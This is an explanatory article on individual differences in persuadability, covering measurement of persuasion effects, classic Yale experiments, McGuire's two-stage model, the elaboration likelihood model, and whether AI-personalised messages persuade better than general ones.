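# Individual persuadability and personalised persuasion

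## What persuadability means and how it can be measured

Persuadability is how much a persuasive message changes a particular person's attitudes, beliefs or behaviour. Some people who read a leaflet or hear a speech change their minds a good deal, and others hardly at all. Since at least the 1950s, psychologists have asked whether this difference comes from the person, the message, or the match between them. Political scientists, marketers and health educators have a practical interest in the question because, if people differ in what moves them, a message written for one person should persuade that person better than one written for everyone. Large language models have made it easy to write such messages for each person, but whether doing so is worthwhile remains disputed. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), a study of persuasion by language models, cites experiments in which messages adapted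 to personality or values were more persuasive than generic ones, and other large experiments in which personalising added little to a strong generic prompt.

### Persuasion and the persuasion effect

Druckman (2022), in *A Framework for the Study of Persuasion*, adopts a standard definition from the communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe, in which persuasion is a successful and intentional attempt to influence someone's mental state by communicating, where that person has some freedom to resist. This definition excludes coercion and accidental influence. It also counts only successful attempts, which makes it awkward for measuring how much persuasion took place. In *Persuasion in Parallel*, the political scientist Alexander Coppock (2019) defines persuasion as the causal effect of information on attitudes. This definition is better suited to measurement because an effect can be large, zero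 or negative.

A persuasive message can change several things. *Matching the Intervention to Its Intended Outcome* (Albarracín and Zhou, 2025) distinguishes beliefs (judgements of probability), attitudes (evaluations) and behaviours (overt actions). For example, a homeowner may believe that insulation will cut the heating bill and like the idea of insulating, but never call a builder.

Druckman describes a common model of how beliefs feed into attitudes. A person's attitude to an object is a weighted sum of evaluations, v₁w₁ + v₂w₂ and so on, where each v is how good or bad the object looks in one respect, each w is how much that respect matters to the person, and the weights add up to 1. Suppose a housing development looks good for the economy and bad for the environment, and a message improves its economic rating by 2 points. If two people both understand and believe the message, one who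 gives the economy a weight of 0.5 moves by 1 point overall, while one who gives it a weight of 0.1 moves by only 0.2. The model therefore offers one simple reason why a message might work better on some recipients than others.

In *An Overview of Persuasibility Research*, the psychologists Janis and Hovland (1959) used "attitude change" only for cases where the recipient has internalised the message, so that perceptions, feelings and actions change along with stated judgements. They used "opinion change" more narrowly, for a real change in a stated belief or value judgement. Neither term covered people who only pretend to agree. Janis and Hovland admitted that almost all experiments had studied only opinion change, because it is much easier to measure reliably. Most experiments since then have the same limitation.

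The persuasion effect is the difference between what a person thinks after a message and what the same person would have thought without it. Coppock gives the example of a progressive voter whose uncle argues at Thanksgiving for tougher border security. After the argument, the voter rates extra spending on border measures other than a wall at 25 out of 100. Had the uncle stayed away, the rating would have been 20, so the effect is 5 points. The argument also lowers the voter's liking for the uncle from 90 to 8. People can be persuaded by arguments they detest, so asking them whether they found a message convincing is a poor way to find out whether it worked.

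### What a control group is for

The same person can't both receive a message and not receive it, so an individual's persuasion effect can't be observed directly. Experimenters instead compare groups. They randomly assign people to receive the message (the treatment group) or not (the control group). With enough people, the two groups resemble each other in everything except the message, so the difference between their average answers estimates the average persuasion effect.

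Coppock, Emily Ekins and David Kirby ran such an experiment with a newspaper article by Senator Rand Paul that called for a flat income tax of 14.5%. The treatment group read the article, the control group read nothing, and both then rated a flat tax from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly favour). *Persuasion in Parallel* (Coppock, 2021), a later draft of the same book, reports that among 860 people recruited through an online marketplace for small paid tasks, the article raised support by 1.13 points among Republicans and 0.54 points among Democrats. Both parties moved in the same direction, as Coppock stresses, but the Republican effect is about twice the Democratic one, and the standard errors (0.20 and 0.15) make it unlikely that chance alone produced the gap. Party is a moderator here, meaning a characteristic that makes a persuasion effect larger or smaller.

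In the typical study of persuasion by AI, as described in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), researchers ask people how strongly they agree with a statement, have them talk with a language model, and ask again. The difference between a participant's two answers is a change score. It doesn't measure persuadability alone, because it also includes second thoughts the person would have had anyway and careless clicking. A control group that answers the same question twice, with no persuasion in between, lets researchers subtract the average effect of these influences, but not the effect on each person.

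Researchers can ask people how persuadable they are, as Jones and colleagues did with a questionnaire, but the answers record how people see themselves. *Heterogeneity in the effects of online persuasion* (2012) reports two experiments that repeatedly exposed the same participants to influence strategies and estimated each person's response to each strategy. Self-reported traits, such as need for cognition (how much a person enjoys and seeks effortful thinking), accounted for only a small part of the variation in those responses.

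### Units

The simplest unit for measuring a persuasive effect is the percentage point. If 50% of the control group and 55% of the treatment group support a policy, the effect is 5 percentage points. When people answer on a scale, the effect is a number of scale points, as in the flat-tax experiment.

Studies use different scales, so researchers often convert their results into standard deviations, the standard deviation being a measure of how widely answers spread around their average. The standardised difference d is

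d = (treatment average − control average) / standard deviation within the groups.

A d of 0.5 means that the groups differ by half a standard deviation. Textbooks often label 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, but *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science* points out that these labels are arbitrary. An intervention that reliably reduced suicides would matter a great deal even at d = 0.1. Coppock puts the usual effect of an op-ed, a video advertisement or a summary of a scientific finding at about five percentage points, or a tenth of a standard deviation. These two figures are exactly equal when people split evenly on a yes-or-no question, because the standard deviation is then 50 percentage points.

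The other common unit, the correlation r, runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely people's answers are related to which group they were in. With groups of equal size, d = 2r / √(1 − r²), so an r of 0.10 corresponds to a d of about 0.20. At that size, if answers follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the group with the higher average will be more favourable than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ.

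The meaning of a d or r depends on what it compares. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, reviewed 1,149 studies of 30 choices in writing messages, such as whether to tell a story or use humour. The median difference between the two options was an r of about 0.10. O'Keefe and Hoeken stress that their figures compare one message with another, not with no message, and so don't support some readers' conclusion that persuasive messages barely work. If one leaflet raises support by 9 points and another by 8, both are effective and the difference between them is small. Claims for personalised messages, meaning those chosen or written using information about the recipient, are nearly always claims about the difference between two messages.

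### Bound and unbound predispositions

Janis and Hovland proposed a way to sort the reasons people differ in persuadability. They called the characteristics that make recipients more or less responsive "predispositions", and classified each by how many kinds of message it applies to.

A bound predisposition affects how a person responds to only one class of messages. Some are bound to a topic. For example, a person with strong aggressive needs may readily accept any message that demands harsh punishment for rule-breakers, without being unusually persuadable on other topics. Others are bound to a style of argument or a type of appeal, since people differ in how easily a message can frighten or shame them. Predispositions can also be bound to the source. Janis and Hovland cite an early study in which students who were influenced more by authority figures than by peers tended to have more self-confidence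 and stronger authoritarian leanings. Others may be bound to the medium, as some people may respond more to a conversation than to a newspaper. Predispositions may also be bound to the setting, and Janis and Hovland mention evidence that messages were more persuasive when people received them while eating a snack.

An unbound predisposition, or general persuadability, is the part of a person's persuadability that stays the same across all messages, whatever their topic, source or medium.

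Janis and Hovland distinguish unbound from bound attributes by their weights in regression equations. Each class of message would have its own equation, which predicts how much a person will change by multiplying each of the person's attributes by a weight. An unbound attribute has a sizeable weight in every equation, while a bound attribute has a high weight in some and a weight near zero in others.

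They treated "bound" and "unbound" as the ends of a continuum. A strong wish to conform, for example, might make a person somewhat easier to persuade by any message and much easier to persuade by messages that promise social approval. An attribute might also look unbound only because nobody had tested it widely enough. It could predict responses to every speech, film and pamphlet in the laboratory but not to face-to-face conversation. They therefore considered a bound factor of broad scope almost as valuable a finding as an unbound one.

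### The effect as a sum of four parts

The same idea can take a more compact form:

effect of message m on person i = average + person(i) + message(m) + fit(i,m)

The average covers all the people and messages being considered. Person(i) is how much more or less person i responds than other people, regardless of the message. Message(m) is how much better or worse message m works than other messages, regardless of who reads it. Fit(i,m) is the remaining effect, positive or negative, that is specific to pairing person i with message m.

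Janis and Hovland's equations turn into the sum if each weight is split into its average across messages and its deviation from that average. If the wish to conform has a weight of 3 for a message that promises social approval and 1 for a message full of statistics, its average weight is 2. A person one unit above the population average in the wish to conform then gets +2 in the person term for both messages, and a fit of +1 for the approval message and −1 for the statistical one. An attribute with the same weight for every message contributes only to the person term, and an attribute whose weights average zero contributes only to fit.

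The size of each term depends on which messages the experimenter chose. If every message in an experiment argues for nuclear power, people already inclined towards it may respond strongly to all of them and appear highly persuadable in general. If the experiment also included messages against nuclear power, what looked like a person term would turn out to be fit between person and message.

The main views of persuadability disagree about which terms are large:

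- On the view that some people are easier to persuade in general, which Janis and Field tested with ten messages, person(i) is large.
- A second view has traits act through the stages of attention, understanding and acceptance. A trait may help a person understand a message and also make that person slower to accept it. Its net influence then depends on how demanding the message is, so the person term may be modest and part of the fit term should be predictable from the message's difficulty.
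- For those who hold that messages work when they suit the recipient, fit(i,m) is large.
- Coppock and others argue that people respond much alike. Person(i) and fit(i,m) are then both small, and what matters is the average and perhaps the quality of the message.

### Two people and two messages

In an invented example, Ana and Ben may each read one of two leaflets on home insulation, one about saving money and the other about the climate. The table gives the persuasion effect, in points of attitude change, under three of these views.

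| View | Ana, money | Ana, climate | Ben, money | Ben, climate | Average with best single leaflet | Average with best leaflet for each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General trait | 6 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Fit | 6 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Common response | 5 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 5 |

The overall average effect is 4 points in every row, so an experiment that reported only that average could not distinguish between the views. But the campaigner's best strategy depends on which view is right. If fit matters, sending Ana the money leaflet and Ben the climate leaflet yields 6 points per person, compared with 4 if both get the same leaflet. Under a common response, the campaigner should find the better leaflet and send it to everyone. Under a general trait, the choice of leaflet makes no difference, but information about Ana and Ben still helps the campaigner decide whom to contact, because someone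 who can send only one leaflet should send it to Ana.

Personalising helps only when different people have different best messages, which may not be the case even when there is some fit. If Ana instead moves by 7 points for the money leaflet and 3 for the climate one, and Ben by 4 and 2, the money leaflet's advantage is 4 points for Ana and 2 for Ben, so the fit term is not zero. But the money leaflet is still best for both, so choosing separately for each gains nothing.

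### General, targeted and tailored messages

A general message goes to everyone in the same form, like the mass-produced health brochures that *One size does not fit all* aimed to improve on. Targeting means choosing a message for a group of people who share characteristics, such as women over fifty or undecided voters in one district. In politics this is often called microtargeting. Rimer and Kreuter (2006), in *Advancing tailored health communication*, define tailored health communication as information and behaviour-change strategies aimed at a single individual. The writer first assesses that individual, then bases the message on whatever sets them apart from other people and bears on the outcome. To count as tailored, a letter must do more than insert the recipient's name. It could, for example, respond to the reasons a particular smoker gave for not quitting.

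Definitions of "tailoring" and "personalisation" vary widely, so readers of the original studies should check what each one did. *Clarifying the Concepts of Personalization and Tailoring of eHealth Technologies* (ten Klooster, Kip and colleagues, 2024) collected 28 different definitions of tailoring and 16 of personalisation from publications and interviews with experts. Some contradict each other. One school uses "tailoring" for adapting to groups and "personalisation" for adapting to individuals, while another uses "tailoring" for individuals and "targeting" for groups.

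Tailoring also differs from fit, because tailoring is something a writer does and fit is part of the resulting effect. A writer can tailor a message carefully and still get the recipient wrong, while a general message can suit someone by luck. *Tailored and targeted health communication* (2003) reports that tailored messages seem to stimulate more thought than untailored ones, but that untailored messages that happen to suit a reader have similar effects.

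This makes the choice of comparison important. Argyle et al. (2025) tested four AI-written persuasive strategies, including messages customised to the reader's traits and beliefs, and all four changed attitudes relative to a control group. That result shows that the messages worked, but showing that customising helped would also require a group that reads a good general message. Even then, a customised message might win only because it is better written, an effect that belongs in message(m). To control for this, researchers can compare a message matched to the recipient with a mismatched one, written for a different sort of person. But a mismatched message is easier to beat than a good general one. In the fit row of the table, the matched leaflet beats the mismatched one by 4 points and beats the best single leaflet, averaged over Ana and Ben, by only 2.

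## The view that some people are easier to persuade in general

On the trait view, people differ in general persuadability much as they differ in talkativeness. Someone persuaded by an article about taxes is also more likely than average to be persuaded by a film about diet or a neighbour's opinion of the mayor. The trait is a tendency across many messages, so a devout believer may be impossible to persuade about religion and still be easy to persuade overall.

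Such a trait could plausibly begin in childhood. *Sex Differences in Opinion Change* (Ronald Jones, 1976) describes a 1959 theory by the psychologists Abelson and Lesser that children learn how to respond to disagreement from dealing with their parents. Abelson and Lesser defined persuadability as the probability that a person will respond by trying to reach agreement with the communicator. This habit is a response to disagreement itself, so it should appear whatever the subject.

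### Janis and Field's test

Irving Janis and Peter Field designed the best-known test of the idea at Yale. They published it in 1956 and returned to it in the 1959 volume *Personality and Persuasibility*. Earlier researchers had used only a few messages with similar arguments, so a person who looked persuadable might just have liked the topic or the style. Janis and Field gave 185 high-school students ten one-page articles, which argued opposite sides of five unrelated topics and used a different kind of appeal for each topic.

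| Topic | First article | Opposing article | Kind of appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil defence | Expand it to 25 million people | Cut it to about 2,000 trained people | Fear |
| Cancer research | An all-out effort could bring a cure within two years | A cure is at least 30 years away | Logic and expert opinion |
| Hindenburg, German president after the First World War | A democratic statesman | A tyrant who aided Hitler | Heroes and villains |
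| Classical music on the radio | There should be less of it | There will be much more of it | Social approval |
| Jack O'Keefe, television comedian | His show will flop | He is a rising star | Enjoyment |

The students first answered 15 opinion questions, three on each topic. They then read the first five articles and answered the three relevant questions again after each one. In a second session they did the same with the opposing articles. Janis and Field expected general persuadability to show most clearly on the topics of Hindenburg and the fictional O'Keefe, because students would have few existing opinions about either.

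Because the two articles argued opposite sides of a topic, a student who already favoured one side would not be mistaken for someone generally persuadable. To score highly on both, the student had to be persuaded in one direction and then in the other.

Each of the 30 answers given after an article could earn one point, and only the direction of the change counted. A student who first wrote that civil defence needed 5 million people, and raised this to 10 million after the first article, earned a point. If the opposing article then brought the figure down to 7 million, the student earned no second point, because the answer had to fall below the original 5 million. Janis and Field set this stricter rule because the effect of the first article might fade on its own between the sessions.

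Many students did reverse themselves in this way, and the same students tended to do so across topics. The total score had a reliability of .81, where 1 would mean that students' scores agreed perfectly with their scores on another set of similar articles. Janis and Field also found a general factor, a dimension common to the responses to the different articles. This is the strongest evidence for the trait view because it comes from how people responded to arguments rather than how they described themselves.

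### How much the trait explains

A reliability of .81 sounds high, but it owes a lot to the length of the test. A standard formula, named after the psychologists Spearman and Brown, relates the reliability R of a test with k parts to the average correlation r between any two of the parts:

R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With ten articles and an R of .81, r comes to about .30. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that another explains, so students' responses to the cancer article would explain about 9% of the variation in their responses to the Hindenburg article.

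Longer tests predict better, because chance and the peculiarities of single articles average out. The table shows how well the total score on tests of different lengths would predict the response to one further article of the same sort, if responses to every pair of articles correlated at .30.

| Articles in the test | Reliability | Correlation with response to one further article | Variation explained |
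|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .30 | .30 | 9% |
| 3 | .56 | .41 | 17% |
| 10 | .81 | .49 | 24% |
| 30 | .93 | .53 | 28% |
| No limit | 1.00 | .55 | 30% |

Even a perfect measure of general persuadability would leave about 70% of the variation in responses to a single article unexplained. Some of that variation comes from how well each article suited each student, and some is noise, because three questions measure an opinion only roughly. The test can't separate the two because each student read each article only once.

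The 30% may be too high, because the test has no control group that answers the questions three times without reading anything. A student who answers carelessly will change answers on every topic, and will gain a point whenever a change happens to go the right way. If some students are more careless than others, their carelessness will look like a general trait of persuadability.

### How general is general?

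All ten Yale messages were short written articles that students read at school. Janis and Hovland warned that using such similar messages could make a predisposition look unbound, meaning independent of the type of communication, and later work gives their warning some support.

Critics of the Yale test complained that its topics appealed mainly to boys, which might explain why girls had seemed easier to persuade. Ronald Jones wrote two new versions of the test, one about traditionally male interests and jobs and one about traditionally female ones. He gave each of 266 students at a rural Michigan high school the original or one of the new versions, expecting students to be more persuadable on the other sex's topics. Girls scored higher overall, but the gap came from the version about female interests, on which boys scored significantly lower, contrary to his prediction. The difference between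 the sexes therefore depended on the topic. Reading ability, which might have affected how well students took in the articles, did not predict the scores.

An even broader version of the trait view would hold that people who yield to arguments also yield to hypnotists, crowds and leading questions. Tasso (2004), in *Suggestion and Suggestibility*, gave 110 college students nine behavioural tests of suggestibility. In one, the body-sway test, a person stands with closed eyes while the experimenter suggests that they are falling. Others measured conformity, persuadability and response to a placebo. Tasso expected the nine tests to form three groups, with persuadability alongside conformity and yielding to leading questions. The results fitted neither that pattern nor a simpler one, and Tasso concluded that suggestibility is neither a single trait nor a related family of abilities. These results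 are much stronger evidence against the broad version than against Janis and Field's view, because only one of the nine tests concerned persuasion, and single tests are noisy.

Some traits predict how people respond to social pressure. Briñol and Petty, in *Individual Differences in Attitude Change*, cite correlations between authoritarianism (deference to established authority and traditional values) and both giving in to a group's wrong judgements (.39) and obeying an experimenter's orders (.44). These are large for personality research. But people can go along with a group or obey an order without changing their beliefs, and Briñol and Petty found little research on whether authoritarians are also easier to persuade by argument.

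A high need for closure, meaning a desire for definite answers and a dislike of ambiguity, can make people easier or harder to persuade depending on the topic. They are easier to persuade than others when they have no information about a topic, because accepting someone else's view settles the matter, and harder to persuade when they already have an opinion, because keeping it also settles the matter. Over a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar topics, such a trait could strongly influence individual responses but have almost no influence on general persuadability.

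### Asking people how persuadable they are

Testing every participant on ten articles takes time, so researchers have often preferred questionnaires. These already gave disappointing results in the Yale studies. For example, students' feelings of social inadequacy were associated with higher persuadability among boys but not among girls. Janis and Field suggested that girls were brought up to yield regardless of their personality, so individual traits made less difference. Even if they were right, a questionnaire that predicts persuadability only among boys is a poor measure of a general trait.

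Later questionnaires include more direct questions about persuasion. In 2004, Pablo Briñol, Derek Rucker and colleagues developed a resistance-to-persuasion scale, with statements such as "It is hard for me to change my ideas." In two studies, they compared people's scores with how much their attitudes changed after reading messages. People who considered themselves resistant did change less if they were low in need for cognition, but tended to change more if they were high in it.

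Briñol and Petty explain the reversal as a correction. People who aren't thinking hard may reject a message because they see themselves as stubborn. People who think carefully may notice that they are being stubborn and try to be fair, and sometimes they overcorrect. If this is right, people's beliefs about their own persuadability affect whether they are persuaded, and people who give the same answer on the questionnaire can behave in opposite ways.

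Briñol, Rucker and colleagues had more success when they asked people how they resist persuasion. Their bolster-counterargue scale distinguishes people who defend an opinion by recalling the reasons for it (bolstering) from people who attack the opposing case (counterarguing). In two experiments, people who scored higher on either part changed their attitudes less. Those who said they bolstered also produced more bolstering thoughts, and those who said they counterargued produced more counterarguments. People may be better at reporting how they respond to arguments than whether arguments usually persuade them.

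The Susceptibility to Persuasion scale (StP-II), which Modic, Anderson and Palomäki published in 2018, is broader. Its ten subscales cover characteristics that other research had linked to being persuadable, including need for cognition, attitudes to advertising, and premeditation, the habit of thinking before acting. The researchers validated the scale against people's responses to scams. This is a useful test with real consequences, but falling for a scam is different from being persuaded by an argument. Someone who acts on impulse may send money to a fraudster and still be slow to change an opinion about trade policy.

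### Personality and opposing arguments

Researchers can also measure broad personality traits instead of asking people about persuasion. In *A Persuadable Type?*, Nai, Schemeil and Valli (2023) recruited 1,199 Americans online in November 2018 and measured their Big Five traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and emotional stability) and three "dark" traits (narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism). Participants rated from 0 to 10 how far they supported slowing the economy to counter climate change. They then read an argument against their own position, presented as coming from an unbiased expert report, said how reasonable it was, and gave their opinion again. They then repeated these steps for free trade.

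On each issue, nearly half the participants did not change their position. About 43% moved towards the opposing argument, by an average of 2.6 points on climate and 2.2 on trade, and between a quarter and a third of them switched sides.

More conscientious people found the opposing arguments more reasonable but changed their views less. Extraverts found the arguments less reasonable, but those who changed their views at all were more likely to switch sides. People higher in narcissism changed their views more. People higher in psychopathy were more likely to switch sides, while more agreeable people were unexpectedly less likely to. Openness had no clear relationship with persuasion, though it might seem the trait most likely to make a person persuadable.

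A careful reader can grant that an opponent has a point and still keep their original view. But Nai and colleagues held the rating of the argument constant when they estimated the effect of conscientiousness on opinion, so conscientious people moved less only in comparison with others who found the argument equally reasonable. Conscientious people also tended to find the argument more reasonable, so they may not have moved much less overall. The effect was modest and reached statistical significance only when the two issues were pooled.

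These findings have other limits as evidence for a persuadable type. The questionnaire measured each of the Big Five with only two statements. The study had no control group, and it left out the 8% (climate) and 9% (trade) who moved away from the argument. Some of those people probably changed their answers by chance. Chance changes should go in both directions, so a similar share of participants may have moved towards the argument without being persuaded by it. Nai and colleagues also tested which traits went with movement, but not whether the people who moved on climate were the ones who moved on trade, which the trait view depends on.

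### The questionnaires against a persuasive AI

Jones and colleagues put the StP-II to a harder test in the first three of their four experiments. Undergraduates answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts. They then discussed five of the questions with an AI adviser, which had instructions to argue for a particular answer, right or wrong, and afterwards they could change their own answers. (In the third experiment, some students received only a one-line hint instead of a conversation.)

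Within each experiment, StP-II scores were only weakly and inconsistently related to who changed their answers. When Jones and colleagues pooled the three experiments, a student who scored one standard deviation higher on the scale was 3.9 percentage points more likely to adopt the adviser's answer. If students adopt the adviser's answer about half the time, this difference corresponds to a correlation of about .08, which explains less than 1% of the variation.

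Circumstances mattered far more than students' StP-II scores. In the first experiment, where students learned the right answer after each conversation, an adviser that had been right four times in a row persuaded 95% of them on the final question, compared with 61% for one that had been wrong four times in a row. Students' confidence in the particular answer also mattered a lot. Jones and colleagues estimated that an AI would talk 82% of people out of a correct answer they held with 50% confidence, but only 60% out of one they held with 90% confidence. Students one standard deviation above and below the StP-II average differed by about 8 points. Because a person's confidence varies from question to question, its effect is not evidence of a general trait.

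Need for cognition accounted for most of the StP-II's predictive power. Students who enjoyed effortful thinking were harder to persuade, again by 3.9 points per standard deviation. No other subscale reliably predicted persuasion after Jones and colleagues corrected for testing ten of them. Students who liked advertising or acted without premeditation tended to be easier to persuade, but these associations were too weak to rely on. The total score may therefore combine several traits, with need for cognition mattering when an adviser presents dense arguments and others perhaps mattering when a fraudster asks for money.

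Students who claimed more knowledge of physics, logic or probability were more confident and more often right at the start, but the adviser persuaded them just as easily as the others. On the last question of the first experiment, most students followed the adviser that was always wrong, even though they rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7.

### Measuring the trait by behaviour

A defender of the trait view can answer that all this evidence counts against questionnaires, not the trait itself. Janis and Field did not rely on students' opinions of themselves, but observed how they responded to ten articles and found consistency. People may have little insight into how persuadable they are, or may not like to admit it. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, participants also filled in the StP-II after the conversations, so having just been persuaded, or having resisted, could have affected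 their answers.

Statistics also support the reply. A single response is a noisy measure of any trait, and no questionnaire can predict noise. If the Yale figures are a guide, even a perfect questionnaire would correlate at only about .55 with the response to one message, so judging a questionnaire by one or two conversations makes it look worse than it is. Still, .08 is far below .55, and although the two settings are too different for an exact comparison, noise in the outcome is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The existing questionnaires mostly don't measure whatever made the Yale students consistent.

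Behaviour over many messages is therefore the better measure of persuadability, but it takes a lot of work to collect. To find the persuadable people on a mailing list, a campaigner would have to send each person about ten messages, on both sides of several issues, and record their opinions each time. The resulting scores would explain about a quarter of the variation in how those people responded to the next message, provided it resembled the ones in the test.

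## The view that traits act through attention, understanding and acceptance

A general trait of persuadability would make a person easier or harder to persuade whatever the message. In 1968 the American social psychologist William McGuire explained why most traits are unlikely to do this. A message has to get through several steps before it changes anyone's mind, and a trait that helps at one step often hinders at another. Intelligent readers, for example, follow a difficult argument more easily but are also quicker to notice its flaws.

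### McGuire's two stages

To be persuaded, a recipient has to pay attention to a message, understand it and accept it. McGuire combined attention and understanding into one stage, reception, and called acceptance yielding. The chance of persuasion is then

P(persuasion) = P(reception) × P(yielding)

where P(yielding) is the chance that people accept a message once they have taken it in. Suppose 75% of the people who get a leaflet pay attention to it, and 80% of those understand it. Reception is 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.60. If 60% of the people who understood the leaflet accept it, it persuades 0.60 × 0.60, or 36%, of everyone who got it.

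The table applies the formula to a trait such as intelligence or self-esteem, which McGuire expected to raise reception and lower yielding. Each cell shows reception times yielding, using invented numbers.

| Message | Low level of the trait | Middle level | High level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | .3 × .8 = .24 | .6 × .6 = .36 | .9 × .3 = .27 |
| So simple that nearly everyone takes it in | .9 × .8 = .72 | .9 × .6 = .54 | .9 × .3 = .27 |
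| Hard to follow but compelling | .3 × .8 = .24 | .6 × .75 = .45 | .9 × .7 = .63 |

With the ordinary message, people in the middle are the easiest to persuade. Moving from a low to a middle level of the trait doubles reception and cuts yielding by only a quarter, so persuasion rises. Moving from middle to high raises reception by half but halves yielding, so persuasion falls. More of the trait increases persuasion only when it raises reception by a larger factor than it reduces yielding. If reception grows by half, for example, persuasion rises only if yielding falls by less than a third.

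When a message is very simple, people high in the trait lose their advantage in reception. Only yielding still varies, so people low in the trait become the easiest to persuade. Few people can follow a difficult message, but if its arguments are excellent, most of those who do will accept it, so people high in the trait become the easiest to persuade. The same trait can therefore go with more persuasion, less persuasion or no difference.

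This would make general persuadability hard to find. Averaged over the three messages, the chance of persuasion is .40 for people low in the trait, .45 for those in the middle and .39 for those high in it. In the four-part sum, the person term is never more than 4 percentage points in either direction, while the fit term reaches about 22 points for some pairings. A researcher who mixed the three kinds of message would conclude that the trait hardly mattered. A researcher who used only the ordinary message and calculated a correlation would conclude the same, because a correlation measures how well a straight line fits and the curve for that message is almost the same height at both ends.

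Results would also depend on who took part. If students at a selective university all fall between the middle and high levels of intelligence, an experiment on them with the ordinary message would show that intelligence makes people harder to persuade. An experiment on people between the low and middle levels would show the reverse.

### Self-esteem and intelligence

Early experiments had conflicted in this way. Briñol and Petty cite a 1954 study by Janis in which people with higher self-esteem were harder to persuade, and a 1957 study by Berkowitz and Lundy in which they were easier. Studies of intelligence conflicted too. McGuire could reconcile such findings by supposing that differences in yielding had mattered more in some experiments and differences in reception in others.

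In 1992 Nancy Rhodes and Wendy Wood tested McGuire's account with a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies. People with moderate self-esteem changed their minds more than people with low or high self-esteem, as McGuire had predicted. McGuire's explanation was that people with low self-esteem have trouble taking the message in, perhaps because they are distracted or withdrawn, while people with high self-esteem take it in but trust their own opinion more.

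Rhodes and Wood found that less intelligent people were generally easier to persuade. With the available studies, they could not test whether persuasion also fell at the lowest levels of intelligence, which would require comparing at least three levels. The result fits McGuire's model if most of the messages were easy enough for nearly everyone to follow. But it fits equally well with a simpler theory in which intelligent people are better at arguing back and reception plays no part.

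The self-esteem result is better evidence for two stages, because a theory with only one stage would normally predict a steady rise or fall. But none of these studies could assign people high or low self-esteem, and people who differ in self-esteem also differ in other ways. Briñol and Petty add that the curve could come from differences in how people think about a message rather than whether they take it in.

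### Whether the model can be refuted

A model that allows a trait to have a positive, negative or curved relationship with persuasion risks explaining any result after the fact. For example, reading ability did not predict persuadability in Ronald Jones's study of Michigan high-school students, which looks like evidence that reception was unimportant. A defender of McGuire could answer that good readers took in more of the articles but also rejected more of what they took in, so the two effects cancelled out. Nobody could disprove this without measuring reception and yielding separately.

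McGuire replied that the situation determines how much each stage matters, and that researchers can assess the situation before they see the results. If a message is a single plain sentence, differences in reception can't matter much, so a trait that lowers yielding should lower persuasion. If the message is long and technical, the same trait should lower persuasion less, or even increase it. An experimenter can write both versions, use a short quiz to check how much people understood, and see whether the relationship between the trait and persuasion changes as predicted.

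The model also excludes some patterns, provided its two parts behave simply. Let t be the level of the trait. If reception rises in a straight line, a + bt, and yielding falls in a straight line, c − dt, their product is

ac + (bc − ad)t − bdt²

Because b and d are both positive, the last term always bends the curve downwards, so people in the middle can be the easiest to persuade but never the hardest. If Rhodes and Wood had found that people with moderate self-esteem were persuaded least, that would have counted against McGuire's model without refuting it, because reception and yielding might change in uneven steps, and some uneven steps produce a dip in the middle.

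A more direct problem is that researchers usually measure reception by asking people what they remember of a message, and memory turned out to predict persuasion poorly. In several early experiments, a more credible speaker or a different order of arguments changed people's opinions without a matching change in how much they remembered. McGuire acknowledged this weak link between memory and persuasion in his own review. His model can accommodate the finding about credible speakers, because credibility should affect yielding but not reception. But if people who remember the same arguments respond to them so differently, much of the explanation must lie in what happens after reception, which the model labels "yielding" but does not explain.

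### The elaboration likelihood model

The psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed the elaboration likelihood model in the 1980s to explain how persuasion works. By elaboration they meant thinking about the information that bears on an issue, such as checking a claim against one's own knowledge or working out what a proposal would cost. People may elaborate anywhere from hardly at all to a great deal. How much they do depends on their motivation, such as whether the issue affects them, and their ability, such as whether they have the time, knowledge and quiet to think about it.

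People who think hard about a message are persuaded, or put off, by their own thoughts about it. A strong argument produces mostly favourable thoughts and moves them towards the message, while a weak one produces objections and may move them away. Petty and Cacioppo called this the central route to persuasion. People who think little take the peripheral route. They rely on cues, which are features such as an expert's name or a long list of reasons that suggest the message is right without any need to examine its arguments.

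McGuire's formula fits the peripheral route poorly, if at all. Someone who sees only that a professor supports a proposal may come to support it too, even though their reception of the arguments is close to zero.

An experiment by Klein and Webster (2000), which Briñol and Petty describe, shows both routes. Participants read a message about a new telephone answering machine that contained either three or nine arguments, which were either strong or weak. People with a high need for closure, who want a definite answer quickly, responded more to the number of arguments than to their quality, while people with a low need for closure paid more attention to quality. In a second study, where no cue offered a quick way to decide, people with a high need for closure also read the message carefully. They were able to evaluate arguments but preferred not to when an easier cue was available.

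The route also affects how long persuasion lasts. Attitudes that people have thought through should last longer, better resist later attacks and influence behaviour more. Two people whose attitudes change equally at first may therefore differ a month later.

Because nobody can observe elaboration directly, researchers infer it from the gap between the effects of strong and weak arguments. If people respond much more favourably to strong arguments than to weak ones, they must have been thinking about the arguments. To choose arguments, Petty and Cacioppo tested them on readers whom they asked to think carefully, and counted an argument as strong if it produced mostly favourable thoughts. This is a reasonable way to build an experiment, but the results provide little evidence about what makes an argument strong.

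### Need for cognition

Some people think more carefully about arguments than others because they enjoy thinking. This trait is known as need for cognition, and Cacioppo and Petty measured it with statements such as "I prefer complex to simple problems." People who agree with such statements should be more affected by whether an argument is strong or weak, but they are not necessarily harder to persuade.

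Suppose a reader high in need for cognition moves 7 points after strong arguments and 1 point after weak ones, while a reader low in it moves 5 and 3. Both move 4 points on average, so neither is more persuadable in general, but the strength of the arguments affects the first reader more. An experiment that used only weak arguments would make need for cognition look like resistance to persuasion, and one that used only strong arguments would make it look like openness. This is one possible reason students who enjoyed effortful thinking resisted the AI advisers in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, which did not vary argument strength separately.

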